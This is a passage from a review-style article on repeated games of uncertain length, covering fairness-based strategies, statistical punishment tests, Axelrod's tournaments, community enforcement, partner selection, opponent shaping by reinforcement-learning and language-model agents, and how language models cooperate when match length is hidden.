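A simple calculation for Chicken shows how much this delay matters. Suppose LAFF yields for d rounds and takes turns from then on, while the bully dares throughout. Compared with taking turns from the start, the bully gains 0.375 per round before LAFF reacts and loses 0.125 per round afterwards. In a match of known length, bullying pays if LAFF needs more than a quarter of the match to react. With a constant continuation probability p, it pays if pᵈ < 0.75:

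| Rounds before LAFF reacts | Bullying pays if matches average fewer than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35 rounds |
| 100 | 348 rounds |
| 1,000 | about 3,500 rounds |

An opponent who knows LAFF's tests can do even better by daring for d rounds and then taking turns, which keeps the early gain without a later loss. The theorem still holds because the gain per round becomes negligible in a very long match, but most matches between strangers are not that long.

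Another limitation is that LAFF's fairness threshold is fixed, so it may fail to cooperate with an opponent that has a different but reasonable idea of a fair deal. It also punishes any opponent whose rule leaves LAFF with less than its fair payoff, even if the opponent gains nothing from that rule and so has no reason to choose it.

### Committing to an algorithm in advance

LAFF is given both players' payoffs but not how the opponent behaves. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies the reverse case. The learner doesn't know the opponent's payoffs, only the probability of each of several possible types. It announces its algorithm before play starts and assumes that the opponent will then choose the plan that earns the opponent the most over the whole match.

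Comparing all possible algorithms directly would be hopeless, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each one by its *menu*. Over a long match, each pair of moves occurs in some share of the rounds. The menu is the set of all combinations of these shares that an opponent can bring about by its choice of moves. Each combination is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs, so the learner's problem becomes designing a menu from which each type of opponent will pick a combination that suits the learner.

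For example, suppose the opponent in Chicken may be either ordinary, with the usual payoffs, or stubborn, with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0 when both players dare. The table shows what the learner earns against each type under four commitments.

| Learner's commitment | Ordinary opponent | Stubborn opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare, but yield every fifth round to an opponent who keeps daring | 1 | 0.05 |
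| Take turns, but dare for good if the opponent breaks the arrangement | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The third commitment does better than always daring because it offers the stubborn type something that the ordinary type doesn't want. An ordinary opponent would average only 0.2 by daring throughout, so it prefers to yield and get 0.25. Taking turns is the best of the four unless the learner is more than about 61 per cent sure that the opponent is ordinary.

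If the learner's algorithm must have no external regret, a computer can find the best one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of moves and types. This is possible because all algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. The learner can therefore offer each type a particular outcome and fall back on an algorithm with no swap regret if the opponent departs from that outcome.

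However, an opponent who always dares can exploit this restriction, because an algorithm with no external regret has to yield to it in nearly every round. Both types in the example can then get 1 per round, the most the game offers, while the learner gets 0.25. Committing to take turns gets the learner 0.625 because the commitment includes a threat that would cause regret if the learner had to carry it out.

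Without the restriction, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can efficiently find a nearly optimal algorithm if either the game or the number of types is small. When both are large, deciding whether any algorithm can hold each type to a given maximum payoff, a central step in their method, is NP-hard. An efficient solution would need a different approach, though this result doesn't prove that the whole problem is hard.

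One algorithm is designed for a learner that seeks the highest payoff against whichever opponent type is worst for it. The learner starts by assuming it can enforce an ambitious menu. If play reaches a point where no move would let it enforce that menu, it restarts with a more cautious one.

All these results describe average payoffs over long matches, and the algorithms take the number of rounds as an input. The results also depend on the opponent believing the announcement. An ordinary opponent who hasn't heard that the learner will dare permanently has no reason to take turns.

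### Deciding when to punish

Players also need the right evidence before they carry out a threat. If two players have agreed to choose their moves at random in certain proportions, no single move proves that either has broken the agreement. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) presents a strategy in which each player runs a statistical test on the other's moves and punishes permanently once the evidence is strong enough. The paper compares this with anti-doping programmes, which sanction athletes whose blood values over time become too unlikely for someone who is clean.

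One version uses an *anytime-valid* test, which limits the chance of ever punishing an honest opponent, however long the match lasts. Suppose the opponent has agreed to dare half the time, but the player suspects it of daring three quarters of the time. The player starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the opponent dares and by 0.5 whenever it yields, and punishes if the score reaches 20. An honest opponent has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being punished. An opponent who always dares is punished after eight rounds, and one who dares three quarters of the time after roughly 25.

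Like the confidence intervals in Li and Huang's poker agent, this test suits a match of hidden length. But Capitaine and colleagues prove that it deters only opponents who cheat at a constant rate from the start. In the example, 100 rounds of honest play would typically lower the score so much that an opponent could then dare three quarters of the time for about 130 rounds before the score reached 20.

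The other version divides the match into batches of equal length and tests each one separately, so past good behaviour doesn't count. It deters every kind of cheating, and the threat remains credible after all but some very unlikely histories. However, it has no overall limit on false alarms. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, two honest players testing each other would have an 87 per cent chance of ending their cooperation by mistake within 20 batches.

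## Opponents drawn at random from a population

When each opponent is drawn at random from a known pool, the player can use the pool's mix of strategies as a prior, rather than guessing one as they would for a single stranger. If 30 per cent of the pool plays tit-for-tat, there is a 30 per cent chance that the next opponent does. The player then wants the strategy with the highest average score over the whole pool, which may not be a best response to any particular member.

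### A pool of two strategies

Suppose the pool contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and a constant defector doesn't, so the player knows its opponent's type after one round and has to guess only on its first move. The table gives expected total payoffs for three plans when matches last 5 or 20 rounds on average (continuation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95).

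| Plan | 5 rounds, vs tit-for-tat | 5 rounds, vs defector | 20 rounds, vs tit-for-tat | 20 rounds, vs defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy the opponent | 15 | 4 | 60 | 19 |
| Defect first, then cooperate if the opponent opened with cooperation | 14.6 | 5 | 59.15 | 20 |
| Always defect | 9 | 5 | 24 | 20 |

In the shorter matches, opening with cooperation earns 6 points more than constant defection against tit-for-tat and 1 point less against a defector. Opening with cooperation therefore does better if more than one in seven pool members (14 per cent) play tit-for-tat. In the longer matches, the threshold is one in 37 (2.7 per cent).

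The second plan is much harder to beat. Against tit-for-tat, it loses only 0.4 points in the shorter matches and 0.85 in the longer ones, and it saves a full point against every defector. Opening with cooperation does better only if tit-for-tat makes up more than 71 per cent of the population in the shorter matches, or more than 54 per cent in the longer ones. Even in very long matches the threshold stays above one half, because provoking tit-for-tat once always loses less than 1 point.

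If grim trigger replaces tit-for-tat in the pool, an opening defection rules out later cooperation, and the thresholds fall back to 14 and 2.7 per cent. A player therefore has more reason to open by cooperating when the opponents in the pool are less forgiving.

Defecting first also works badly once everyone does it. If two players using the second plan meet, both defect in round one, each concludes that the other always defects, and they never cooperate.

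### Axelrod's tournaments

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program played every other program, so a program's average score was its expected score against a random member of the field.

For the first tournament, 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma submitted programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Everyone knew that each match would last 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match, compared with 600 for unbroken mutual cooperation. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that don't defect first, at least until the very end. They earned about 600 points against one another, so their order depended mainly on how they scored against the other seven entries. Against one of these, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the third-place program only 158.

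Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the same scores to test a different format, which divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. Both had beaten tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, the score when a player cooperates with it for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. Knowing the match length apparently contributed to their success.

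The second tournament removed that advantage by setting match lengths at random. The five lengths Axelrod drew ranged from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the 62 entrants could also study the first tournament's results before designing their programs. Tit-for-tat won again, but with some luck. When Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times, tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent.

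The second pool also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants knew that it had won before and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, programs in the pool cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, most of the top places went to computer-trained strategies, which cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another large tournament, in which 176 strategies played without knowing the match length. Tit-for-tat won none of the tournament's 50,000 repetitions.

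### Noise, length and planted opponents

Tit-for-tat also does worse with noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Knight and colleagues found that 1 per cent noise reduced cooperation in the second tournament from 75 to 65 per cent and cost tit-for-tat its first place. Borufsen's program, which has a rule for escaping from alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

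Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants. Matches had a fixed length in some tournaments and ended at random in others, with or without noise. No strategy did well in all four combinations. Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant in their tournament, except when there was both noise and a random ending.

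*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that defecting strategies dominated once the chance of ending exceeded 10 per cent per round, so that matches averaged fewer than ten rounds. In longer matches, trained strategies and others that punish defection, including grim trigger, ranked highest. Cooperating with grim trigger is already worthwhile in matches that average two rounds, so the ten-round threshold probably reflects the pools, which included many opponents that did not reward cooperation.

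Entrants can also manipulate the pool. In a 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries. Its programs recognised one another and colluded to raise the scores of a few, three of which took the top three places. A pool can also change without collusion as successful strategies spread, which is how LAFF took over in the population simulation. In either case, a prior based on earlier opponents may be out of date.

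### Punishment by the whole community

In these tournaments, a player could still punish an opponent later in the same match. If every match lasts one round and players can't recognise anyone they have met before, a victim can't punish the player who defected.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience. Each member cooperates until they encounter a defection, then defects against everyone. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys later work on this idea, known as contagion.

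At first, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, one defection spreads to about 64 per cent of the players after ten rounds and 98 per cent after twelve. In a population of a million, it takes ten more rounds to spread as far. With Axelrod's payoffs and a constant chance that play continues, starting the contagion and defecting from then on is unprofitable if the expected number of rounds is at least about 14 for 1,000 players, or about 29 for a million.

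The threat of contagion is weakened because a patient player who meets a defection early on may prefer to keep cooperating to slow its spread. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, a public random signal occasionally prompts everyone to start cooperating again. The punishment is then just severe enough that nobody gains by starting a contagion, and players who find that one has already begun have no reason to keep cooperating. Because cooperation restarts, it also survives a small number of accidental defections.

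Cooperation sustained by the threat of contagion breaks down when some players always defect. If 10 of 1,000 players do so, defection spreads to more than 70 per cent of the population after seven rounds. Restarting cooperation helps only briefly, because the same players defect again.

More complicated strategies can't solve this problem either. Wolitzky describes a theorem for populations in which each player has a small, independent chance of being a constant defector. If the population is large enough, average payoffs in every Nash equilibrium are close to those of mutual defection, no matter how patient the players are. This is because a rational player who always defects only raises the number of constant defectors from, say, ten to eleven. The rest of the population can hardly detect the difference, so its behaviour barely changes and the extra defector goes almost unpunished.

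Players who recognise each other can do better by using grim trigger separately with each partner, but only if the same pairs meet often. In larger groups, they need information about people they have rarely or never met. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions if partners can gossip, telling each other what they know about everyone else's standing.

### Matches that a player can end

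Players who can leave a partner have another way to punish a defector. But Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues point out in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that in large populations, defectors may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner. If everyone cooperates with new partners, a defector who moves on after each round earns 5 points each time, while a cooperator who stays with another cooperator earns 3.

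One remedy is to give players information about new partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learning agents could choose partners who had cooperated in their previous interaction, so cooperating made an agent more likely to find partners. Another is to impose a rule for leaving a partner. One of the four fixed rules in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), "out-for-tat", keeps a pair together only if both players cooperated.

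Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, simulated 20 Q-learning agents using Axelrod's payoffs. After each round, either agent in a pair could leave, and the simulation then matched both at random with other available agents. An agent knew nothing about a new partner. Each learning episode lasted 20 rounds, but the agents had no round counter, so they couldn't learn to defect at the end. They could only distinguish the first round with a partner from later ones and react to the partner's last move.

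Within 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect in the first round of a new match. Cooperation in later rounds took between 100,000 and a million episodes to become common. After 5 million episodes, about 75 per cent of outcomes were mutual cooperation. Most agents defected against a new partner but stayed for a second round. From then on they either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and many left partners who defected. When the agents could not choose whether to stay and met partners at random, they quickly learned to defect.

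This pattern requires forgiveness. Two agents that defect in round one and then play tit-for-tat will keep copying each other's defections, so at least one of them has to cooperate in round two despite the other's defection in round one.

### Why defecting first deters exploiters

Opening with defection makes it less attractive to exploit a partner and move on. Suppose every new pair defects for the first k rounds and cooperates afterwards, and each player leaves a partner who breaks this pattern. A player in a cooperating pair who defects gains 2 points at once. The partner leaves, and the defector has to go through k rounds of mutual defection with someone new, losing 2 points in each. If p is the chance that play continues after each round, with the same partner or another, defecting doesn't pay when

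p + p² + … + pᵏ ≥ 1.

One round of opening defection is therefore enough only if play is certain to continue. Two rounds are enough if p is at least 0.62.

One round was enough in the simulation, but Russell and colleagues note that no cooperative equilibrium of this short form exists in a two-player model where the relationship simply restarts after a deviation. They argue that an agent loses more by leaving its partner when it is in a population. Cooperators tend to stay together, so an agent who loses a partner mostly meets other unattached agents, many of whom are defectors. Finding another cooperator may take several attempts, each beginning with a defection.

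The same deterrent also penalises honest newcomers. Russell and colleagues call the opening defections a "hazing period", and every player with a new partner has to go through it, even if their last partner left for unrelated reasons. Two rounds of hazing reduce each player's total from 60 to 56 in a 20-round match, which is a small loss, but from 15 to 11 in a five-round match, which is a proportionally larger one.

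Penalizing newcomers can waste fewer points if the others can identify them. Wolitzky describes how this could work in online marketplaces, where a cheat can return under a new name. New members always cooperate, while established members sometimes defect against them, so starting again under a new name puts the cheat at a disadvantage. A pair earns 6 points in total from a round of mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection. If only the established member defects, the pair still earns 5, although the newcomer gets none of it. The agents in the simulation couldn't do this because neither agent in a new pair knew anything about the other's past.

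### How far the simulation can be generalised

The level of cooperation depended on how finely the agents could divide a match. When Russell and colleagues let them distinguish the first, second and later rounds, mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes. Most agents now defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third. This fits the calculation above, in which two rounds of defection deter exploiters more reliably than one, but the researchers suggest that the extra choices and frequent changes of partner also made it harder to learn which strategies worked best in the long run. They didn't test policies with more stages, so it is unclear whether cooperation would fall further.

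The conditions were also favourable in other ways. All 20 agents used the same learning method, gave future rewards full weight and had millions of episodes to adjust to one another. A newcomer with a different algorithm might leave after an opening defection, or never forgive it. Russell and colleagues leave to future work varying the settings more widely, checking how well longer policies cope with errors and finding out whether people behave the same way.

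Ashlock and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method, in which strategies evolved and agents chose or refused partners based on expected payoffs. Most populations became almost fully cooperative, and some settled into lasting cooperation after a few defections. But when agents tolerated few defections, or when the penalties for refusing a partner and being alone were small, some populations ended up with every agent isolated and no games being played.

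## Training agents against varied and learning opponents

The Q-learning agents described above soon learned to defect when they could not leave their partners. Reinforcement learners, which adjust their strategies by trial and error to raise their own scores, usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why independent learners defect

If two agents start with random play, both learn to defect. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a random player earns 1.5 points more per round on average than cooperating, and a random player doesn't reward cooperation later. Once both agents always defect, one that tries cooperating loses 1 point that round and gains nothing later, so neither has a reason to learn tit-for-tat.

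Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models, each treating the other as a fixed part of its environment. In every pair, each model ended up with 1.00 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection.

### Opponent shaping

An agent shapes its opponent when it takes into account how its own moves change what the opponent learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) introduced the idea in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters, θ₁, to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the opponent's current parameters, θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

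V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because an opponent learns to cooperate more if the agent rewards cooperation. The agent therefore has a reason to become a player with whom cooperation pays. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat.

LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the opponent and requires a model of how the opponent learns. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) avoids both problems by treating a long series of matches as a single game. The opponent updates its strategy after each match, and the M-FOS agent maximises its total over the series, so it can give up points early to change how the opponent plays later. M-FOS agents discovered extortion, which Press and Dyson had described in 2012, by themselves. In simple games, however,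 they could see the opponent's current strategy, which a stranger would not reveal.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a rule that adjusts an agent's strategy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. In a series of 50 prisoner's dilemma matches against an ordinary learner, both sides at first cooperated about half the time. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in 16.4 per cent. Over the whole series, the agent averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90, below its security value of 1.

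Lee and colleagues repeated the series with the agent using its final strategy from the start. This time the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds in the last match, and the agent earned 1.37 per round. The agent had profited from the order in which it changed strategies, as an exploiter does when it builds a false history.

Two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds. But during training, Lee and colleagues scored copies by their average payoff, which gave the copies a direct incentive to cooperate that two strangers would not have.

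### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents can learn to cooperate without any special shaping method if their opponents are varied enough. Their agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of the current match. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with these payoffs:

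| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against players with one round of memory. Such a player has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

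Agents in this pool benefit from identifying what kind of opponent they face. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point in the current round, and the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 points. In a long match against an opponent that reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating next by more than 50 percentage points. If the opponent's chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are each drawn at random, this is true of one in eight such opponents.

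Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, predictive policy improvement, the network learns to predict how matches unfold, simulates the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers explain this cooperation in four steps and tested the first three separately.

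They first trained an agent only against the random players. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a match and switch to a best response, which made it a follower. It could do this even when its network no longer changed between matches.

Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. With A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The most it could have earned while leaving its opponent the security value of 0 was 1.5. With predictive policy improvement, it earned only about 0.9, which was more than its opponent earned but less than it would have earned under mutual cooperation.

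The third step was to train two extortioners against each other. Within a match, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training between matches reinforced the change. Pairs using predictive policy improvement became more cooperative. A2C pairs did too at first, but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

In the mixed pool, the random players give each learner a reason to keep adapting within a match, which leaves it open to extortion by the other learner. Early in training, the two learners tried to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against random players that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

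Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told the agents either the random player's probabilities or that the opponent was a learner, so the agents did not need to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves. In the other, the researchers removed the random players, so the agents had no varied opponents to adapt to. For predictive policy improvement, this second test also replaced the initial training data with purely random moves, but the A2C test only removed the random players and had the same result.

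### How well the explanation holds up

All of these matches lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues considered this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the match were endless. But an agent that sees the whole history could in principle count the rounds and learn to defect in the last one, and defection could then spread backward to earlier rounds. The experiments don't show whether larger networks would learn this, or whether a random ending would prevent it.

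The agents' cooperation also depends on their vulnerability to extortion. Two learners with similar abilities can push each other towards an equal outcome, but the frozen agent in the second step could not push back. Weis and colleagues did not report training a new exploiter against the finished agents from the mixed pool, so these agents might also be open to extortion. Making them harder to exploit could weaken the pressure that led them to cooperate.

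Lee and colleagues trained exploiters against their rule, then trained the rule further against those exploiters. In matching pennies, this reduced a new exploiter's gain from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Their tournaments also show that two shapers may fail to cooperate if they meet only after training. M-FOS and SHAPER, a later method that uses a single network with memory, scored just 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In a version of Chicken that gives each player 3 if both yield and 0 if both dare, they scored 0.06 and 0.26 because both kept daring. Both had trained only against ordinary learners, which tend to give in.

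Against M-FOS in Chicken, the rule that Lee and colleagues had trained on the prisoner's dilemma did not yield and earned 0.11 per round. A version trained on Chicken yielded and earned 0.98, but replacing the first rule with the second raised M-FOS's average score in the tournament from 1.60 to 2.31. LAFF's designers faced the same choice between earning more against a committed bully and using a policy that makes bullying unattractive.

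*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reported an earlier mixed-pool experiment in which shapers cooperated with one another and extorted ordinary learners, without knowing which type they faced. No code was available, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method. Their version learned to shape ordinary learners but did not reproduce the mixed-pool result. The failed replication does not refute the experiments by Weis and colleagues, which used different training methods, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

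Most of this evidence concerns two players. In a game with ten agents, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents using LOLA or another shaping method did worse than agents that judged others by experience and gossip. Shaping may also be less reliable when players hide more from each other. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that targets the opponent's beliefs and can improve play in simple games, but in games with hidden roles its results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future payoffs and on the size of its learning steps.

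### Language models that shape their opponents

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both players were copies of the small open model Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single letter. They played series of five 20-round matches. One player, the shaper, trained only after the whole series, to raise its total score. Its opponent trained after every match to raise its score in that match. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, while the opponent's mentioned only the last round.

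The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. In Chicken, players get 2 each if both yield and lose 5 each if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
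| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's security value was 1. An extortioner that left the opponent with 1 could have earned at most 3.67, and the shaper earned more than that. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The payoffs are for the two models as they were when training stopped. An opponent that kept learning might eventually have found that defecting earned it more.

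The shaper's extra information does not explain its advantage. When one of two ordinary learners received a count of the outcomes in the current match, both still ended up earning 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping also worked against opponents that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, with the shaper earning between 3.95 and 3.99. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced its advantage, but it still earned 3.50 to the opponent's 0.53.

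Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In another test, the researchers raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, from 3 to 6. The opponent learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1.00 without a shaper.

These results come from one small model that could not talk to its opponent or reason in writing before it moved. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping their opponents or harder to shape.

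### Training at one length and playing at another

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested their trained pairs in longer matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.97 per round and the opponent 0.09 in matches of both 50 and 100 rounds, almost the same as in matches of 20. But the opponent's prompt contained nothing about match length, so it could not react to the change, and the shaper had already seen counts covering nearly 100 rounds during training. The test shows that the finished strategies keep working in longer matches, but not how well a shaper would do if its opponent had more or less time to learn.

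Shortening the interaction had a larger effect on SHAPER. Lee and colleagues trained a model on series of 100 matches with 100 rounds each, then tested it on series of 50 matches with 20 rounds each. Its average reward fell from 3.63 to 2.67. Models trained in the shorter format reached 2.97, recovering only about a third of the loss. Much of the rest may be due to the shorter series itself, which leaves a shaper less time to profit from what it has taught its opponent.

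One way to prepare an agent for an uncertain length is to reward it for doing well over several lengths. Lee and colleagues trained their rule to maximise the average of its mean payoffs over roughly the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches. The first match counts towards all four means, so it has about 16 times as much weight as the hundredth. In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, the rule came first after 10 matches, with 1.95 points per round, and again after 50, with 2.18. The number of matches varied, but each match had 20 rounds. The agent's strategy depended only on the previous round, so it could not have learned to defect at the end of a match.

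Agents that can keep track of time may learn habits that suit only the match length they trained on. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that agents trained on single-agent tasks with a limit of five steps often stopped early, even when they could continue for much longer. Agents trained with a limit of 20 steps learned more slowly, so the paper proposed changing the limit as training progressed. For repeated games, a designer could instead draw a new length at random for every match. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Garcia Segura and colleagues tried this.

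## How language models play when the length is hidden

Garcia Segura and colleagues studied language models that had been trained on the game itself. In most experiments, the model has had no such training. An experimenter describes the rules in a prompt, adds the record of earlier rounds and asks for a move. The model's only information about the length of the match comes from the prompt, so a change of wording can turn one kind of hidden length into another.

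### When the prompt gives the odds

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. In most of them, two language models played each other and ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Before every move, a model received the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after that round, and wrote a short explanation of its choice. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

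| Continuation probability | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | not tested | not tested | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile against grim trigger when the continuation probability is at least 1/2, and against tit-for-tat when it is at least 2/3. A player who maximizes expected payoff therefore has little reason to play differently at 0.75 than at 0.9, but should defect against both strategies at 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this pattern, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the matches that were least likely to continue.

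Players with higher scores also became more common from one phase of a tournament to the next. At 0.25, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places by the fifth phase, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The models' stated reasons changed with the odds too. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify about a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. When the chance of another round was 0.9, the Gemini models mentioned the match length or the chance of an ending in 65 per cent of the explanations on which the two classifiers agreed, and discussed the opponent's strategy in 92 per cent. At 0.25, these shares were 99 and 30 per cent. The shift is reasonable, since an opponent's habits matter little in a match that will probably end after one round. The GPT models mentioned the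 ending less often as it became more likely, in 58 per cent of explanations at 0.9, 43 per cent at 0.75 and three out of ten at 0.25.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations guide their moves, and they cite a match in which Gemini miscalculated. The chance of another round was 0.25, so the expected length was 1.33 rounds, but Gemini calculated four and then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. However, GPT-4o mini once correctly stated the 75 per cent chance of an ending and still chose to cooperate to build trust, so a model can state the odds without using them.

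Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models instructions adapted from Dal Bó's experiment with people. The models played one another in matches that either had a stated length or continued after each round with a stated probability. With Dal Bó's payoffs, cooperating with grim trigger is worthwhile only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. People cooperated more at 0.75 than at 0.5, but the models cooperated in 38 per cent of their choices at both probabilities. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models respond to the mention of future rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

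Their figures for individual models support a narrower conclusion. The next table separates the two Claude models (3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet) from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Expected rounds | Claude, fixed length | Claude, dice | Other four, fixed length | Other four, dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 82% | 18% | 14% |

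Only the Claude models cooperated much more in the dice matches than in the fixed-length ones, even when the continuation probability was zero and both kinds of match lasted exactly one round. The other four models showed no consistent difference. The samples were small, with 32 choices per model for each kind of one-round match.

Ignoring a change in the odds is sometimes reasonable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing the continuation probability between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference. But with the payoffs used, cooperating with grim trigger or tit-for-tat is worthwhile at any probability from 1/2 upwards, so the models had little reason to play differently. An experimenter has to test values on both sides of the threshold to find out whether a model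 uses the odds.

### When the prompt leaves the end open

A model that isn't told the match length has to assume one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* describes a 2026 experiment in which the prompts for a game between competing producers left out the number of rounds. The models seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and behaviour depended heavily on the model.

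*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared an unknown match length with a known one. In each round, two copies of the same model could each attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the match. The prompt gave no points but ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. No match could last more than ten rounds. One version of the prompt gave this number, and the other described the number of rounds as unknown.

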